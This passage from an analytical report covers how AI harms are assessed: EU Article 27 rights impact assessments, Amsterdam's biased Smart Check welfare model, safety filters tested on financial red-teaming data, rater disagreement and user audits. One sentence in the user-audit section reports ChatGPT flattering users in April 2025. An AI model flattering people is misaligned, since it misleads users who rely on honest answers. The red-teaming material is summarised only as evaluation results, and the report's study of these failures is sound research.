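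Two of the paper's contributors had already raised doubts about wider definitions. Habli and McDermid (2024) asked whether safety engineers could realistically address moral, social and economic harms. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" has expanded to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm. Counting a user's frustration arguably expands it in both ways, so the York proposal needs a severity scale that keeps minor annoyance from distracting from injury.

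England's standard for hospital software already counts psychological trauma to patients, so in that respect the proposal is less of a departure than it seems. The proposal's boundary with systemic harm is harder to defend. If robotaxis hit pedestrians more often in poor districts, that would be a systemic injustice, but engineers could measure it with ordinary crash data split by district. The argument that systemic harm is hard to measure is stronger for slow effects, such as a city cutting its bus services because robotaxis have taken the passengers.

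For a robotaxi operator, the wider definition would matter most for near misses. Of the 1,113 pedestrian conflicts that NHTSA analysed, 1,108 ended without a collision. Under the traditional definition, these near misses are useful only as warnings of future injuries. 404 Media describes a video of a Cruise car accelerating into a crosswalk while two women and two children were crossing. Under the York definition, their fright would be a harm, though the operator would have to find them to learn how serious it was.

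## Impact assessments for people's rights: the EU rule and Amsterdam's welfare model

Fearnley and colleagues would leave discrimination to a field other than safety engineering. Under the European Union's AI Act, some deployers will have to address it in a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written study they complete before using a high-risk AI system. Fundamental rights include equal treatment, privacy and access to social assistance, and a deployer can damage any of them without physically injuring anyone.

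Amsterdam did a similar assessment before the Act required one. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model that chose which welfare applications to investigate. The city tested the model for bias, assessed its effects on human rights and consulted welfare recipients. The model still showed bias in real use, and the city abandoned it.

### The deployers that Article 27 covers

Article 27 of the Act contains the duty. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, lending, policing or deciding who gets public benefits. Systems that help to run critical infrastructure are exempt. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, which reproduces the original text, these deployers must write an assessment before first use:

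- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services, such as health care or education
- anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance

Article 27 leaves out many private deployers. A manufacturer that screens job applicants with a high-risk tool doesn't have to assess how the tool affects their rights. The hypothetical bank with the fraud filter wouldn't have to do an assessment either, because the Act's category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

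A city welfare office is a public body, so the article would cover it. The Act can exempt a system from the high-risk class if it only prepares cases for a human decision, as the city might argue a model like Smart Check does, but not if the system profiles people.

### Six elements and one recipient

The assessment has six elements. The table gives entries that Amsterdam could have written for Smart Check.

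| Element | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | The model scores each application, and investigators look into those with high scores |
| For how long and how often | Three months, for every new application |
| Who is likely to be affected | Welfare applicants, including migrants, women and parents |
| Specific risks of harm to them | Investigations of people who did nothing wrong, possibly more often in some groups |
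| Human oversight | Investigators decide what happens to each applicant |
| What the deployer will do if the harm occurs | Handle complaints and, if necessary, stop the pilot |

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, using a template from the EU's AI Office. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's provider. It must update the information if any of the six elements changes.

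Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to inform the people affected. Public authorities must separately register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database and include a summary of the assessment, although entries on policing and migration aren't public.

Many deployers will also have to write a data protection impact assessment, the study of personal data that English hospitals complete alongside their hazard logs. Under the original Article 27, the rights assessment complemented this document. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, instead lets a deployer refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment.

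The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection. The wording partly guards against this, because a deployer can reuse only what already meets a requirement of Article 27. EU data protection law also covers risks to people's rights and freedoms in general, so a good data protection assessment would discuss discrimination.

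But it would focus on people whose data the deployer handles. If an investigation delayed a tenant's welfare payment and the landlord didn't get the rent, the landlord might appear only in the rights assessment, which has to identify everyone likely to be affected.

The data protection rules are stronger in one respect, because they require an organisation to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". Article 27 has no such requirement, and the Act's preamble only suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups.

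### When the duty starts

Article 27 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amendments that came into force six days earlier delayed it. It now applies from December 2, 2027, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had not finished setting up their authorities.

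If a high-risk system intended for public authorities is already on the market or in use by December 2, 2027, its deployers have until August 2, 2030 to comply. For other existing high-risk systems, the duty applies only if the design changes significantly after December 2, 2027.

A private deployer might therefore avoid the duty for years. Under the preamble to the EU's amendments, the date that counts is when the first unit of a type and model went on the market. If a supplier first sold a credit-scoring system in 2026 and never significantly changed it, a bank that started using it in 2029 apparently wouldn't have to assess its effects on rights.

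### A description or a measured effect

Amsterdam could have filled in every row of the table truthfully without knowing how many innocent people its model would flag. Article 27 sets no error rate, test method or level of harm at which a deployer must stop, and three of its six elements are explicitly descriptions.

Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*. They read Article 27 as requiring the deployer first to set out the situations in which it will use the system, then to ask whether that use could breach a legal obligation in each one. On this reading, the deployer assesses the impact on rights only indirectly, so harm that doesn't involve breaking a specific rule could go unrecorded.

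They propose that deployers also ask directly how each situation promotes or damages a right. When rights or interests conflict, the deployer would weigh them by proportionality and revise the conclusion if new facts emerged. A welfare office, for example, would weigh applicants' privacy against the public interest in paying benefits correctly. This would improve the reasoning in an assessment, but the method is qualitative, so it wouldn't supply an error rate either.

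One reply to the criticism is that the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so a deployer that names a risk without estimating either has arguably not described it. Another is that providers must test high-risk systems for accuracy and tell deployers about the systems' limits, and deployers must take that information into account. A third is that before first use, a deployer has no results from its own applicants to measure.

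The argument from the definition is sound, but a deployer could satisfy the definition by writing "medium" beside each risk. Providers' tests can also mislead if a city's applicants differ from the people in the test data. The third reply justifies starting with a description, but it is a weak reason not to require measurements once people are using the system.

The 2026 amendments make measurement easier by letting deployers process especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The same provision specifies that deployers have no obligation to look for bias.

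### Ranking severity without a price

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer a way to rank harms by severity without converting them into money. Severity depends on how grave the harm is for each person (scale), how many people suffer it (scope), and how limited the ability is to restore victims to a position at least equivalent to their earlier one (irremediability).

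Suppose a welfare office investigates some applicants who have done nothing wrong. The table uses invented numbers per 1,000 applicants, and the last column gives the office's own cost.

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Can the office undo it? | Cost to the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra request for bank statements | Slight | 40 people | Almost entirely | €2,000 in staff time |
| Unannounced home visit | Serious intrusion | 10 people | No, though it can apologise | €1,500 in staff time |
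| Late payment that leads to eviction | Loss of a home | 1 person | Only partly | Nothing beyond the benefit it already owed |

The bank statements rank first and the eviction last by cost to the office, but the eviction would probably rank first under the UN principles. Under those principles, a harm can be severe on one criterion alone, and organisations that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. According to the UN human rights office's 2012 guide to the principles, severity should also count for more than likelihood, so a rare eviction can outrank a common but minor harm.

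The principles let a company manage human rights within its ordinary risk system, provided it looks beyond risks to itself. The severity scale in England's hospital software standard already ranks harm to patients in a similar way.

The weakness is that the criteria can conflict. The principles have no formula for deciding whether one eviction is worse than 500 intrusive home visits, so two careful assessors could disagree. Under the principles, companies should consult meaningfully with people who may be affected, since they know what a home visit is like. The principles address companies, but a city could use the same ranking.

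### Voluntary guidance, a scored form and a repealed law

ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's foreseeable effects on individuals, groups and society. Any organisation can use it at any stage of a system's life. It covers when to repeat an assessment, who should approve it and how to document benefits as well as harms, but it sets no pass mark. It supports ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, which requires organisations to assess effects on other people.

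Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Departments must complete it before they automate administrative decisions, and they must publish the results. The answers produce a percentage that places the system in one of four levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects at the low end to irreversible effects at the top. Higher levels bring stricter rules, and at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

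A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points for mitigation gets a 15 per cent reduction in its score. This lowers a score of 54 per cent, which is level III, to about 46 per cent, which is level II. Some mitigation points reward steps such as consultation and documented procedures, so the level can fall without evidence that the system makes fewer mistakes.

Colorado planned to require assessments from private deployers too. Its 2024 AI law included annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law never took effect because the governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before its June 30 start date (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). The new law's duties begin on January 1, 2027. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay them, according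 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not require deployers to do impact assessments. Deployers must tell people that they use automated technology in important decisions, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse outcome, and keep records for three years. A person with an adverse outcome can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, but only as far as a review is "commercially reasonable".

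These rights help people who know that a decision went against them. They would do little for someone a model like Smart Check wrongly selected for investigation, because the law excludes fraud-prevention technology from its definition of an important decision. Even without that exclusion, an applicant whom the office investigated and then paid in full would probably not have suffered an "adverse outcome". No single applicant could see that the model flagged one group more often than another, but an impact assessment with a bias test might show it.

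### How Smart Check selected applications

The most detailed account of Smart Check comes from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam gave them versions of the model and its documentation. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to place some trust in the city, which couldn't exactly reproduce all of its own earlier results. But Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the totals largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

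Amsterdam had reason to be careful. The Dutch national government had earlier used an algorithm to help look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and can send a suspicious one to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and payments may be late while they work. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article. Caseworkers flagged about 7 per cent of people, so at least 35 of every 1,000 applicants faced an investigation that found no wrongdoing.

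Smart Check would eventually have replaced the caseworker's first check. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding real problems. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection, so it counted benefits to residents as well as to its own budget.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine learning that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

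The developers of Amsterdam's welfare model trained it on 3,400 past investigations. If earlier staff had treated one group more harshly, the model could learn to do the same. The city admitted that labelling a case "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective, so every error rate depends on the judgement of the staff who checked the cases.

### Four measures of fairness

A model can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. The table gives results for the first version of Smart Check.

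| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share: share of the whole group flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among people who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

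On the false discovery rate, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. On the other three measures, non-Dutch applicants fared worse.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It considered the false discovery rate too focused on the model's efficiency. This was a reasonable choice, but it leaves some inequality in place. The measures are related as follows:

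false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that did not warrant investigation

The figures imply that 53.0 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40.3 per cent of non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. If the city cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7 per cent, the same as for Dutch applicants, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would be 13.7 ÷ 40.3, or 34 per cent. An innocent non-Dutch applicant would still be almost a third more likely to be flagged than an innocent Dutch one.

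### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

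The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite biases to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without this test, the city might have assumed that its staff were fair.

To correct the model, developers changed how much each past case counted in training. An invented example shows how. Of 100 Western applicants in the data, 40 are investigation-worthy, and of 100 non-Western applicants, 60 are. The overall rate is 50 per cent. A common formula divides the number of cases each group would have at the overall rate by the number it actually has:

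| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 |

With these weights, both groups have a rate of 50 per cent, so the model gains less from using characteristics that merely correlate with nationality. The weighting corrects past investigators' error if they were biased, but makes the data less accurate if the groups really differed.

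After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city said in its entry on the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

After the correction, men were still more likely than women to be flagged wrongly. The correction widened the gap between parents and other applicants, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. When groups have different underlying rates, narrowing the gap on one measure generally widens it on another.

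Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unequal results within the group, such as discrimination against migrant women.

### The pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and its flags now had consequences. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

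| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model in tests | Reweighted model in pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Parenthood | No figure | Parents | Parents, by a wider margin | Parents |

The city's own bias analysis didn't cover parents, and the last row comes from the journalists' tests. The model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and it was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

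Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half the training cases were worth investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, and the city could have corrected for this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the biases is harder to explain.

Chance may partly explain why the model wrongly flagged women more often in the pilot. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of them, or 80. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged, a difference of 18. Chance alone would typically move that difference by about 13, so the pilot would give only weak evidence of a lasting bias against women.

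The two main accounts differ on whether the city could compare the model with its staff. According to the MIT Technology Review article, a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which made a direct comparison impossible. If so, the only benchmark was the earlier test of caseworkers, which came from a different period.

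### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted to keep testing and refining it, perhaps for 12 months. At the pilot's pace, the city would have received about 6,400 applications in a year, enough to distinguish a lasting 22 per cent gap from chance in the illustration above. But on the same assumptions, the model would have wrongly flagged about 700 people in that time.

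In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that continuing would have been very hard to justify if the model turned out to have "enormous bias", and that other parties would have rightly criticised him. So he was considering the political risk as well as the harm to applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city shelved the whole project in the autumn of 2024. It had spent an estimated €535,000.

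Stopping the model did not remove the bias from welfare checks. Applicants went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times. Officials had held the model to a standard that they did not apply to the caseworkers.

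### What the welfare recipients objected to

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member body that included welfare recipients and their advocates. Staff first presented the plan in the autumn of 2021, about two years after work began, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022, two months before the first bias test, the Participation Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the model disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

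A low fraud rate makes wrongful flags hard to avoid. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applicants are fraudsters, and a model catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 24 fraudsters and 97 other people, or about four people wrongly for each fraudster caught. Smart Check also looked for major errors that weren't fraud, which would reduce the share of false flags.

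The table separates the concerns of the council and other critics by what a bias test could show about them.

| Concern | Who raised it | What a bias test could show |
|---|---|---|
| The model may discriminate | Council | The size of the gap, for the groups tested |
| Fraud is too rare to justify scoring everyone | Council | The number of wrongful flags, but not how many are acceptable |
| Officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls" | Henk Kroon, a welfare advocate | Nothing; the city would have to study how people get errors corrected |
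| A city shouldn't judge people's future behaviour from data about the past | De Zwart | Nothing; this is a political and legal question |
| Recipients have more urgent problems, such as rising living costs | Council member Anke van der Vliet and other advocates | Nothing |

If the model had made mistakes equally often for every group, that would have resolved only the first concern. De Koning attributed the opposition partly to emotion and fear of another scandal, which may describe the mood of the meetings, but the argument about proportionality is based on a number the city could have checked.

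### What the consultation changed

In response to the consultation with the council, the city reduced the number of characteristics the model used and dropped some that could introduce bias, including age. These changes may also have affected the later findings, but the published accounts include no test of the model with and without them.

The council asked in March 2022 for the project to end, but the city had no obligation to follow its advice and started the pilot 15 months later. The data protection officer, an external privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Members of the elected city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, when officials were already preparing the pilot.

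The pilot results best explain why the city stopped. Lighthouse Reports also mentions growing political pressure, and the recipients' objections may have added to that pressure, but Groot Wassink's stated reason was bias. The council had warned of a discriminatory system from the start. Van der Vliet said this was "precisely one of the reasons" it had opposed the pilot, and that the existing process was also discriminatory. The warning was right, though neither the council nor the city predicted which groups would fare worse.

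The council might have had more effect if the city had consulted it earlier. By 2021 the city had already decided to look for incorrect applications, so the council could influence how the model did that but had little chance to propose a different purpose. De Zwart suggested a model that finds people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Those people were missing from Smart Check's data, so even a perfect test of its errors would not have counted the welfare they miss out on.

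## Experiments on which failures each viewpoint finds

In Amsterdam, welfare recipients raised objections that the city's bias tests could not have settled, but one case can't show how often people with different viewpoints find different problems. Experiments can estimate this better, because researchers can give the same material to different people or filters and compare what each flags.

### Filters built for the general public

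Many companies protect a chatbot with a filter, or guardrail, which flags user messages or chatbot answers that contain anything on a list of harms. Most lists cover dangers to the general public, such as violence, hate speech and crime. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg, which sells data and software to financial firms, tested four of these filters on financial material in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025).

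The material came from four red-teaming events, in which people with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance tried to make question-answering systems misbehave. Annotators judged 5,898 of the 10,400 inputs and 772 of the 7,340 outputs from these events unsafe. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should flag.

The researchers counted an item as unsafe if it fell into any category on a list they had drawn up for investment firms and their technology suppliers. The list covers leaks of confidential information, investment advice, market manipulation, off-topic questions and "headline risk", meaning content that might embarrass the firm without breaking any rule.

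The researchers first ran each filter with its default prompt, then extended the prompt to describe the financial categories. The table gives the results for inputs.

| Filter and prompt | Precision | Recall | Ordinary questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, default | 95% | 7% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, default | 91% | 22% | 0.2% |
| AEGIS, default | 88% | 17% | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma, default | 92% | 10% | 0.0% |
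| Llama Guard, extended | 97% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, extended | 89% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS, extended | 88% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, extended | 79% | 35% | 32.8% |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that a filter flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. With its default prompt, Llama Guard 3 caught 22 per cent of the 5,898 unsafe inputs, or about 1,300. Its precision was 91 per cent, so about 130 of its roughly 1,430 flags were wrong. A manager who reviewed only the flagged items would find about nine in ten correct, but would not see the roughly 4,600 unsafe inputs that the filter missed.

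Extending the prompts helped little. The original Llama Guard got worse, and ShieldGemma improved only by flagging about 213 of the 649 ordinary questions. If one query in 10,000 were malicious, a rate the researchers use as an illustration, the extended ShieldGemma would catch 35 of the 100 malicious queries in a million and wrongly block about 328,000 others. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that training had tied the filters to their original categories. All the filters also did badly on the chatbots' answers, where the best recall was 25 per cent.

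A list made for the general public can therefore miss a firm's risks. Most people would see no danger in the question "Should I buy SPY today?", which is about a fund that tracks the US stock market. But a firm with legal duties about advice could break the rules by answering it. With default prompts, the filters caught between 0 and 32 per cent of requests for financial advice or help with a transaction.

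Some of the failure came from using the filters in an unfamiliar setting, not just from the missing categories. The filters also did poorly on headline risk, which overlaps with the categories on their own lists. Llama Guard 3's reported score on a measure that combines precision and recall was 0.94 out of 1 on its developers' tests but 0.34 on headline risk in the Bloomberg data.

The experiment also didn't test the reverse possibility, that a firm's list misses harm to the public, though the data contain a hint of it. Annotators labelled only 10 of the unsafe inputs as discrimination, because the events had not targeted discrimination and participants were reluctant to try it.

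### Newer filters and tests

The four filters date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since built filters for specialised work. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one on finance, medicine and law. One of their examples is a request for ways to hide "high haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the request is about concealing risk, but a general filter may not recognise the term. On 2,275 examples labelled by experts, the new filter beat WildGuard, a general one, by up to 8.9 per cent on prompts and 15.3 per cent on responses. The new filter had some advantage in this test because its training and test examples came from the same collection.

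*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes sending each input to a filter that specializes in its type of threat. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a filter that accepts an operator's own rules while running, without retraining. But following a long set of rules is still hard. In *SafePyramid* (2026), test cases break about six rules on average, and even frontier models struggle to identify exactly which ones.

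Llama Guard 3 also did poorly in a newer test of AI agents that carry out company workflows. In *LatentRiskBench* (2026), 87 per cent of workflows ended in a policy violation without a guardrail, and 60 per cent with Llama Guard 3. The best guardrail, GuardAgent, reduced violations to 3 per cent of workflows, while task completion fell from 100 to 94 per cent.

Better filters make the choice of policy more important, because if a company's policy lists only harms to the company, even a perfect filter will enforce only that list. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) moves towards the company's viewpoint by scoring how risky each failure is "from a financial perspective" and linking it to regulatory, compliance and operational risks.

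### Raters from different groups

People given the same instructions can still disagree about the same output. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, showed 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts to 637 people from 30 groups, each defined by a combination of gender, ethnicity and age. The raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

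Average differences between groups were modest. For personal harm, a Black rater had a 57 per cent chance of giving a higher score than a White rater, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. For harm to others, the figure was 53 per cent. The gap between women and men also narrowed, from 55 to 52 per cent. Asking raters to think about other people therefore brought the groups' scores closer together, but this doesn't show that the raters guessed other people's reactions correctly.

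Small differences in ratings can still change whether an image is flagged. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and compared the averages. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5 or 6 per cent) that the other panel would probably have passed.

The share would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed. They also had no independent measure of harm, so an extra flag could reflect either a stricter standard or a harm that others missed.

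The earlier raters were trained in safety policy. Compared with the 637 new raters, they missed bias more often than violent or sexual content. Two automated filters also often missed bias. The difference could come from the policy or from the trained raters' backgrounds, which the researchers had not recorded.

A majority vote can hide such disagreements. Suppose only one group recognises a particular insult, and one rater in five belongs to that group. Its members would be a majority on only about 6 per cent of random panels of five, so the label would nearly always be "safe". *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends preserving disagreement where appropriate, because a single label may reflect one group's values. The Bloomberg researchers also used majority votes for their labels.

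The choice of which groups to compare also limits what a study can find. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes a collection of 107,620 comments rated for toxicity, where raters' religious leaning, age and sexuality had the most statistically significant effects on scores. The image study recorded only age out of those three.

### Simulated stakeholders

Because recruiting hundreds of people is expensive, some researchers ask a language model to imitate participants instead. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025), a study led from IBM Research and the University of Copenhagen, took this approach for three AI systems. GPT-4o proposed nine stakeholders for each system, including users, people directly affected and people indirectly affected. For the medical system, these included surgeons, patients and family members.

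A risk-assessment tool, which also runs on language models, then chose risks for each stakeholder from an IBM catalogue. The researchers reworded each stakeholder's description six ways and kept a risk only if it appeared for every version that produced any risks. They counted a conflict whenever at least two stakeholders disagreed about whether something was a risk.

| System | Viewpoints | Risks | Risks with a conflict |
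|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 |
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 |
| Autonomous vehicle | 9 | 25 | 14 |

The conflict count depends heavily on the number of viewpoints, because one dissenter is enough to create a conflict and adding a stakeholder can never remove one. If every viewpoint flags a given risk at random, with a 10 per cent chance, two viewpoints disagree 18 per cent of the time. With eight viewpoints, the chance that some pair disagrees is 57 per cent, and with nine it is 61 per cent. Those figures are close to the results for fraud detection and autonomous vehicles, although the rewording rule should have removed some of the randomness. The average disagreement across all pairs would be a better measure, since in this example it would stay at 18 per cent for any number of viewpoints.

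A lack of recorded risks can also look like agreement in this count. If the rewording rule removed a risk for every stakeholder, the researchers counted no conflict, which may partly explain the low figure for medical diagnosis. They also dropped a ninth stakeholder from the fraud study because the tool found no risks for it. Including it with no risks could only have raised the number of conflicts.

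A more basic problem is that no surgeon, patient or bank customer took part. The results show that a model's answers change with the role in the prompt, but they don't show that real people in those roles would disagree about the same risks. The study also had no record of actual failures to check any viewpoint against.

In the image study, Rastogi and colleagues asked a small language model to rate the images as a member of each group would, then compared its scores with people's. The average rank correlation was 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Leaving aside ties, the model and a person would put two images in the same order about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Without a description of the group, the correlation was only 0.024.

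A larger, newer model might do better. Even a perfect simulation of a group's average view would score below 1, because individual members disagree. But a company that replaces its customers with simulated ones needs evidence that the simulation works for those customers and those harms.

A language model may be more useful as a judge when testers give it facts about the user. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a model that judged chatbot answers gave different safety scores when it knew the user's circumstances, and the gap was largest for highly vulnerable users. Adding realistic personal details to the users' questions improved the answers' scores slightly but didn't close the gap. Because the judge was a model, the study identifies answers worth checking with people but doesn't measure how much harm those answers cause.

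### Audits by ordinary users

*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues that formal audits often miss serious problems that users quickly detect after release. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) suggests this is because auditors may lack the cultural knowledge to recognise a harm, and because some harms arise only in situations they did not foresee. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 fits this account, since users complained about it within days and OpenAI's release tests had not measured it.

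There is less evidence that user audits are generally more effective than expert ones. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) cites an exploratory case study for the claim that they "sometimes" are. Researchers are also more likely to study an audit that found something than a group of users who noticed nothing.

Users may also find more faults simply because they have more conversations. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a team that checks 1,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, while a million user conversations would contain about ten examples. Users might therefore find the fault first even if they had the same background and concerns as the experts.

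Some failures are hard for users to see. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States using scenarios based on reported incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems with how developers collect and use data. Third parties can know even less than users, like the Rite Aid shoppers who didn't know that a camera had matched their faces.

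User audits also find faults late, because people have to encounter a fault before they can report it. The audits are a useful supplement to pre-release tests but can't replace them when one failure could kill someone.

### How teams choose whom to test for

Test designers have to choose which people a test will represent. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a general safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The benchmark's imagined people include a typical user, an unsophisticated malicious user and a user at risk of self-harm, all of whom talk to the system. A test built around them could easily miss harm to people who don't use the system, such as someone who appears in a false answer or loses money to a scam the system helped write.

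Practical limits also affect the choice. The image study included only two gender groups because the researchers had to be able to recruit equal numbers of people for all 30 combinations.

*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Madaio and colleagues on how AI practitioners assess fairness and what support they need. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), which draws on interviews with 26 practitioners across 23 countries, concludes that teams need to agree with the relevant stakeholders on what fairness means in each setting and how to measure it. If a team does this only after choosing its test data, the data may contain nobody from the group that matters.

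### Counting incidents by who was harmed

Reports of real incidents offer a check on these choices. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents from two public databases. Most harmed people or groups who had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image. Malicious use was the most common cause, contributing to 198 incidents. Among incidents that harmed users, developers or deployers, the most common cause was invented facts.

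An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues found the opposite. The vast majority of its 639 incidents, which involved all kinds of AI, harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes it easier for a user to harm someone else. That is plausible, but the methods also differed. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify incidents, while two of the later study's researchers classified theirs by hand.

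The later study's coding rules may have increased the count of harms to people outside the system. The coders recorded at most two harms per incident and kept the most severe, judged partly by the scale of the group affected, so a harm to society could be recorded instead of a harm to one user. If the outcome was unclear from a report, they assumed the worst case.

Public databases also cover harms unevenly. Journalists readily report deepfakes, but when a user gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot, there is no single event to report. The researchers acknowledge that such gradual harms may fall largely on users. A deployer can use the databases' counts to find groups missing from its register, but not to estimate how likely harms are from its own system.

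The *AI Harmonics* framework appears to offer another count by harmed party. Vei and colleagues used 816 expert annotations of real incidents. More than one expert could annotate the same incident, so an incident may be counted more than once. In the human rights category, for example, 40 annotations were for vulnerable groups and 39 were for users.

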